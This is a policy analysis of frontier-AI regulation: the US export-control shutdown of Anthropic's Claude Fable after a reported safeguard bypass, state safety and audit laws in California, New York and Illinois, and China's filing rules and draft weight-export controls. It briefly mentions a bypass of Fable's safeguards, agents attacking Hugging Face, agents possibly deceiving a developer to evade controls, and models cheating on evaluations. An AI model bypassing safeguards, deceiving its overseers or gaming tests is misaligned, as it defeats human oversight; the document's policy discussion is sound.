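Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review companies' applications for export licences. Kessler confirmed that this letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and said it didn't need one. A few officials could therefore impose the control in an afternoon, although lifting it took the approval of several agency heads.

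Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither required him to name a test or a level of ability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the regulation applies only to certain countries, while the order covered foreigners from all countries, including close allies.

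It is also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if it "releases" the technology, and the Bureau has said potential access isn't a release. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

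The government could reply that a foreign company might use Fable's answers to distil a copy. The Harvard article counters by comparing this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes do that, yet the rule on releases to foreigners doesn't cover that version.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of the model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Fable's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

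A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes to Fable's safeguards. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, and the company made more. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

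For these 18 days the government had specialist testers, access to the model and the power to keep it off the market until they were satisfied. No other American case in 2026 combined all three so clearly. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the case for the shutdown looks weak, but this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI hasn't published its own.

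Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these commitments from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw.

Anthropic's own post is more specific. It describes its promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

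- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

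*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the exact terms of the commitments remain secret. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had lost a product they were paying for, had no part in the process either.

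### A line at "Mythos level"

An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a capability threshold, but the official defined it by pointing to one company's product, so a competitor couldn't tell which abilities count or how to measure them.

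Nobody disputed that the model underneath Fable was above this bar. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The disagreement was about whether Fable's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. To settle it, officials needed a standard for how serious a bypass must be to count as a failure of the safeguards, and neither the government nor the industry had one.

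Anthropic has started drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same things. An official could still worry that a technique that worked on harmless tasks could be adapted for harmful ones, and the second measure would require evidence of that.

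With a shared scale, both sides would at least know what to argue about. The companies drafting it also make the products that officials would use it to judge, so the government would need people who can check the scores.

Meanwhile, other developers had to guess what the government would allow. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without a formal order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite the best one.

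### If the weights had been public

Suppose Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June and Lutnick had sent the same letter three days later.

The letter would probably have had no legal effect on them unless the Commerce Department had first made an exception to the rule that excludes published technology.

If Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5's weights for download and obeyed the order just as quickly, it could have deleted its download page by 10 p.m. and asked other websites to do the same. But anyone who had downloaded the weights in the previous three days would still have had them and could have posted them again from another country. Officials would have needed to find and send a letter to each of those people, many of whom would have been outside American jurisdiction.

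If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the bypass Amazon discovered would also have made little difference. Fable's classifiers run alongside the model, so a person running the weights at home could leave them out, and further training could weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Since Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, publishing Fable's weights would have given the public most of what Anthropic was holding back in Mythos.

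The remedy would have failed for the same reason, and so would Lutnick's list of approved organisations. Anthropic could add its new classifier to every copy of Fable in use because it ran the model itself or through cloud companies under contract, but it couldn't have added one to a copy on a stranger's machine.

To stop an open release, officials would have had to act before 9 June. They would have learned little from testing Fable's safeguards, which is what they did. They would have needed to measure what the model could do with the safeguards removed, and to be confident enough in the result to block publication.

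The shutdown gave some customers a reason to want such models. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as having frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate. If many customers follow that advice, this kind of order will affect a smaller share of the models in use.

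### Was the order justified?

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that White House officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and said he hoped Fable would soon return, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). This is a reasonable defence of acting fast. An official who believes a public model can help criminals attack banks can't wait for a public consultation, and a mistaken shutdown of a closed model is fairly easy to undo.

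Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and says this order met none of those conditions. Two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it wants the same rules to apply to its competitors.

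Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who favour controls. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained to Reuters that the order stopped even British and Canadian staff at Anthropic from doing research. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of several attempts at AI oversight, called export authority the "least answerable instrument" available.

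The Cato Institute worries more about motive, because a president who doesn't have to publish reasons or meet a threshold could take a model off the market to punish the developer for its politics. The Fable case gives that worry some support, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The security concern may still have been real, but without published evidence it is hard to rule out retaliation.

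The urgency could excuse a letter without reasons on a Friday evening, but it can't explain why officials still hadn't given reasons after the emergency was over. A statute could allow a short suspension that ends automatically unless officials take their evidence to a judge within a week or two. Anthropic's draft bill from the autumn would also involve a judge, but CAISI would still need to have tests ready that it could defend under cross-examination.

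### Other federal powers

The administration has several other ways to pressure a developer without new legislation. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC could seek an order against a company that advertised safeguards it knew didn't work, though an investigation is far too slow to stop a release. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to reports that the Cato Institute cites.

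The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its reporting rule, is more useful for gathering information. It also lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Neither power clearly allows officials to forbid a release.

The government can also use its position as a customer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The label kept the models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In October, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, ruled out the company's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Losing government business can cost a developer a lot of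 money, but the public can still use its models.

The Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to a ban. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so they fit a hosted model better than export law does. But the sanctions statute has an exception for "informational materials", and the Harvard article suggests that a model's answers might qualify. A developer that had published its weights for anyone to study could try the same argument.

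## State laws that rely on outside auditors

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of frontier models publish documents and report incidents. Illinois will also make the largest developers hire private auditors, and California is writing rules for auditors. None of the three states has a testing body like CAISI, and none can take a model off the market the way the Commerce Department did with Fable.

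### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047 would have gone further than any of these laws. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down, and couldn't have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

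The dispute over open models was mostly about derivatives. Under the bill, these included exact copies of a covered model and versions that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing critical harm. A company that published weights would therefore have had duties concerning copies it could neither see nor change.

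Opponents said that a developer couldn't predict what strangers would do with its model or shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Lawmakers responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Critics such as Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still thought the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights, and it probably would have for the largest models. But if strangers can cheaply fine-tune a model into something dangerous, only the original developer can prevent that, by not publishing the weights.

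Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that a line based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the compute line but dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown and audit requirements, and the rules on derivative models.

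### The same line in three states

*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Officials can apply both tests without examining what a model can do. The revenue test is easier to apply because accountants have already calculated the figure.

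The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two numbers, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models in all three states. California has since added two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

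| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcing office | Staff and funding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Existing offices, no special fee | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Large developers share the cost | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
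| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit; the framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General | Large developers share the cost | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | An auditor asks for state designation | Meet the state's criteria | Government Operations Agency | Existing agency, no special fee | Loss of designation |
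| California AB 1405, from 2029 | An auditor sells AI audits required for compliance with state law | Register and stay independent | Government Operations Agency | Fees from auditors | Removal from the registry |

None of these laws specifies how many technical staff the responsible agency must have. In California and Illinois, the reports go to agencies that mostly deal with disasters such as floods and fires. New York is better placed to build expertise because its new office can write rules and ask developers for more information. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given the attorney general developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency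 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and lawmakers rewrote it to match California's law.

Under all three laws, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The company sets its own capability thresholds. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

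Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. It would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state office could therefore learn of a similar attack from the news. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, and officials may learn more from them than from the formal reports.

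No state can block a model's release on the grounds that it is dangerous. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### Open models and small developers

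None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. The laws define deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. The developer must publish a report on the model by the time of release but doesn't need permission to release it.

In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the legal threshold, so someone who fine-tunes a published model with far less appears to have no duties under these laws. This avoids the main objection to SB 1047, but it also means nobody has to assess a derivative that becomes dangerous after release.

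Suppose two companies each publish an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. One has $2 billion in annual revenue and the other has $100 million. The richer company must publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. The poorer one must publish a short report with details such as the release date and intended uses, and report critical incidents. If it doesn't, the main fines in all three laws don't apply, because they cover only large developers, even though its model may be as useful to an attacker as the richer company's.

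The revenue test therefore exempts start-ups and nonprofits from most of the duties, whether their models are open or closed. It doesn't exempt companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba, which publish open models and earn far more than $500 million. The compute line matters more for them. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the operations needed to cross that line, so the laws wouldn't cover a model like V3 even if Google published it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model above 10^26 operations. Together, the two tests probably still exempt most open releases from the strict duties, although no legislature wrote an exemption for open models.

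New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. All three laws disregard risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to another open model that gives the same ones. An exemption for models no stronger than the best open one would allow that excuse.

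California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models the law covers. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer could know this before training begins. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

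### How an Illinois audit works

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier-model safety, but the state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

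The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the model. An auditor could argue that testing the model is necessary, but a developer could reply that the audit covers compliance, which its records already show.

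That reply would have some merit, because the auditor's job is to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra security for any model that can attack a defended network without help. The auditor can check that the developer ran its tests and acted on the results. But if the tests were too easy, the developer could follow its framework perfectly and still misclassify the model.

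The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but AI auditors have no agreed standard for how many attempts a model should get at a hacking test or how to treat cheating. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer's method was good enough.

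The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. Under the law, officials who ask to see the report also receive a redacted version. The attorney general might obtain more in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a breach.

The audit is also annual, so a developer can publish a model's weights months before an auditor reviews how the developer decided to release them. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The audit can expose careless habits and give a company a reason to keep good records, but it can't check a particular model before release.

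### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive notes that companies could already hire outside testers, and SB 813 doesn't require them to. The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The company being assessed can pay its auditor market rates.

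A developer that hires a designated organisation gets little legal protection. If someone sues over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The organisation must report its methods and any changes in its funding to the state each year, but the law doesn't require it to report its findings on any model.

In January 2026 the bill still included a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes two sets of standards the commission would have published for auditors, one for minimum legal compliance and one for best practice. The final law replaced the commission, a public body that could have developed its own view of what makes a good test, with working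 groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 applies more broadly to audits of AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 only registered auditors can sell these audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't accept a job with a client during an audit or take work that would compromise their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules, and their own professional board investigates complaints against them.

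California will therefore regulate auditors, although SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois does require developers to hire an auditor, but it doesn't license auditors. It could treat a Californian designation as evidence of competence, but its audit duty starts on the day that California's criteria are due, so some developers may have to choose an auditor before California has designated any. In New York, two bills on outside verification, FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) and *A 11636* (2026), had not got past committee by the end of July.

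### The case for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious system called regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet its targets.

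The case for using private testers is strong, especially while governments have so few of their own. Private firms can pay more than the EU AI Office, hire people of any nationality and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. One firm could also serve several governments, so a developer wouldn't need a separate inspection in every state.

But it is much easier to measure accident rates for self-driving cars than catastrophe rates for AI models. If no model has yet caused a catastrophe, officials can learn almost nothing from that record about which regulator is competent. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would take some of the expertise they hoped to buy.

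Auditors can also be captured, because a company that picks its auditor can pick a lenient one. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a public board to inspect auditors. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer but doesn't clearly ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit. California's broader rule against business relationships that compromise the auditor could cover those services.

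Frontier AI may be even more prone to this problem because auditors have so few potential clients. If an auditor earned equal fees from five developers, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. Auditors can also depend on developers for access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. The credits didn't stop METR from publishing a report that embarrassed OpenAI, but a group that depends on such gifts can't easily investigate a company that refuses to give them.

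An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can make audits more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

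Illinois could copy much of this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from fees on developers. Rechecking their results would be harder, because an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke with a standard instrument, while testers still disagree about how to measure a model's hacking ability.

### How much the state still has to know

Outside auditors can reduce the number of specialists a state needs, but the state still needs some who can judge the auditors' work. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's own aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, an international panel found that officials hadn't understood a flight-control system well enough to assess it independently.

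A state that relies on auditors needs at least a few people who can read a report on a hacking test and ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it used and whether its filters were off. They should also be able to repeat some of the tests, so that auditors know the state may catch careless work. Officials need the full report to do this, but Illinois's redacted copy may omit the most important details. The Illinois attorney general would also need an expert witness to prove in court that a developer broke its own framework.

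Even registering auditors could cost California $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an agency estimate cited in the Legislature's analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1405. The final version differs, so the cost may too. The top of that range is as much as Congress gives CAISI to test models. New York and Illinois can at least charge developers to fund their offices. Sharing one team of specialists would be cheaper for all three states than hiring three teams, and their laws are similar enough to make that practical.

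### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

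An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress. The draft Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both override some state laws, but the Great American AI Act had stalled by July 2026. Supporters of a single federal law reasonably object to duplication, although the three states have reduced it by copying one another. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, its author, Jerry McNerney, complained in a California State Senate press release that the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

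The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute also required independent audits. Six companies promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord, but this probably wouldn't meet Illinois's condition because the Accord is voluntary. A company could still hire the same firm for both jobs. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so Congress could still override it before anyone learns how well it works.

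## China: registration before release and proposed limits on exporting weights

China already requires a company to pass a government check before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Neither the European Union nor any American state has this requirement. The check mainly concerns the content of a model's output, and it applies to services rather than weights. In October 2026 the government proposed a separate control on sending the weights of strong models abroad.

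### The check on public services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any public chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

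The provider runs the tests itself or hires someone to do so, then applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials also put batches of questions to the models. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. The CAC had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since.

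A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets the pass marks. These are the main ones:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

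The questions come from banks that the provider must build and update. They cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and privacy breaches. The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese history or politics at all. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach.

This kind of test is cheap and fairly precise. With 1,000 questions, a 90% score has an uncertainty range of about four percentage points, compared with about 50 points for AISI's ten attempts at a simulated attack. But the CAC's test measures how often a service gives a bad answer with its filters on. A model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking once someone removed the filters. TC260-003 directs providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that might deceive people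 or copy themselves, but sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

Publishing weights doesn't appear to trigger the check. The Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering a service to the public in China, so a developer could upload weights to a foreign website without filing. Most large developers file anyway because they also run chatbots in China. They have another reason to file under TC260-003, because companies that build a service on somebody else's model are supposed to use one that has been filed.

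The filing system shows that a government can make hundreds of companies submit to a check before launch, but not that officials can tell which models are dangerous, because they have been checking for something else.

Some Chinese institutions test models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set "red lines", which have no legal force, and found that none of the models it tested had crossed them. In November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China was speeding up new safety standards for developers, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese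 Statecraft*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that China's standards body has also begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

### The summer's talks and a professor's three tiers

Reports about China's plans for open models in mid-2026 often mixed up two things, the first of which was a set of private meetings. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The limits could have covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the options went as far as barring public release. The Financial Times described a narrower idea, in which foreigners could still use the most advanced models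 online but could no longer download their weights (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026)).

The other was a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, trace it to a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen suggested three tiers:

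- Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would file with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within a tightly controlled group.

By late July the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public through one of its commentary accounts. That suggests some official sympathy for them, but Chen's tiers were never a government draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) noted at the time that there was no published regulation, only the reported meetings and one unofficial proposal.

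Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that are banned from publication. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon. Unlike the CAC's check, this would be a capability threshold, and somebody would have to test each model for those abilities before release.

### What the October draft covers

The official text came on 16 October, when the ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement No. 48. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue that bans some exports and requires licences for others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any one of three conditions:

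- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first condition uses the same threshold as Biden's order and California's law, but no Chinese model meets it yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

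The second already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. If the Qwen model's name means that 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active for each token, as Qwen names usually do, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly twelve times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3. Counting parameters therefore suits China's large mixture-of-experts models better than counting operations, and an official can check the number from the weights. But a developer can easily avoid the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

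The ranking condition comes closest to measuring ability, but it is the vaguest. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. It counts rankings for overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that leaderboards often disagree and that a top-ten place in one narrow category might be enough. A weaker model could therefore need a licence because it ranked highly for worldwide use or safety.

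Training data can also bring a model under the draft. The ministries would ban exports of large models that are trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and offered as a service. Those trained on "important data" would need a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) describes an exception for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, provided the developer meets several safety conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) treated data and size as a combined test, but the law firms read them as separate triggers. Under a combined test, a 2-trillion-parameter model trained without important data could be exported freely.

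The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need an export licence if it meets certain benchmarks. These capability thresholds would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a strong coding model can do some of what each rule covers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the treatment of such a model may depend partly on whether its developer designed it mainly for sensitive uses.

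### How the draft treats open weights

A restricted model could reach foreign users in several ways, and the draft treats them differently:

| Route to the foreign user | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on a device | Not an export of the model |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Customer's servers abroad | Licence |
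| New open-source release | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights already public | Not covered |

The Chinese ministries care about whether the technology itself leaves the country. This is close to the opposite of the American order against Fable, which treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as needing a licence.

The proposed controls are also lenient towards open publication. The Commerce Ministry said automatic licensing would allow such exports once they were registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, and the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. So if Moonshot had a 3-trillion-parameter model, it might need a full licence to install it on one Brazilian company's servers but only an automatic one to publish it for everyone. American export law has a similar oddity.

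The draft is therefore milder on open weights than the limits on downloads reported in July or Chen's second tier, which would require a security assessment. The main exception is technology on the banned list, because automatic licences are available only for restricted items. Akin cautions that the ministries haven't released all the details of these easier procedures. If officials later decided to examine each open release properly, they could use the licence requirement that would already be in place.

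CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open models. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Thorbecke's reading fits the text better, since the draft creates a way to restrict releases but includes a promise that most publishers can still release their models.

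### What is already in force

The bans and licences were still proposals when the consultation closed on 15 November. Bloomberg called them a draft two days later, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, also described them as proposals. The ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by then.

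Registration, however, has been compulsory since 16 October. A company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can require registration in other cases. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

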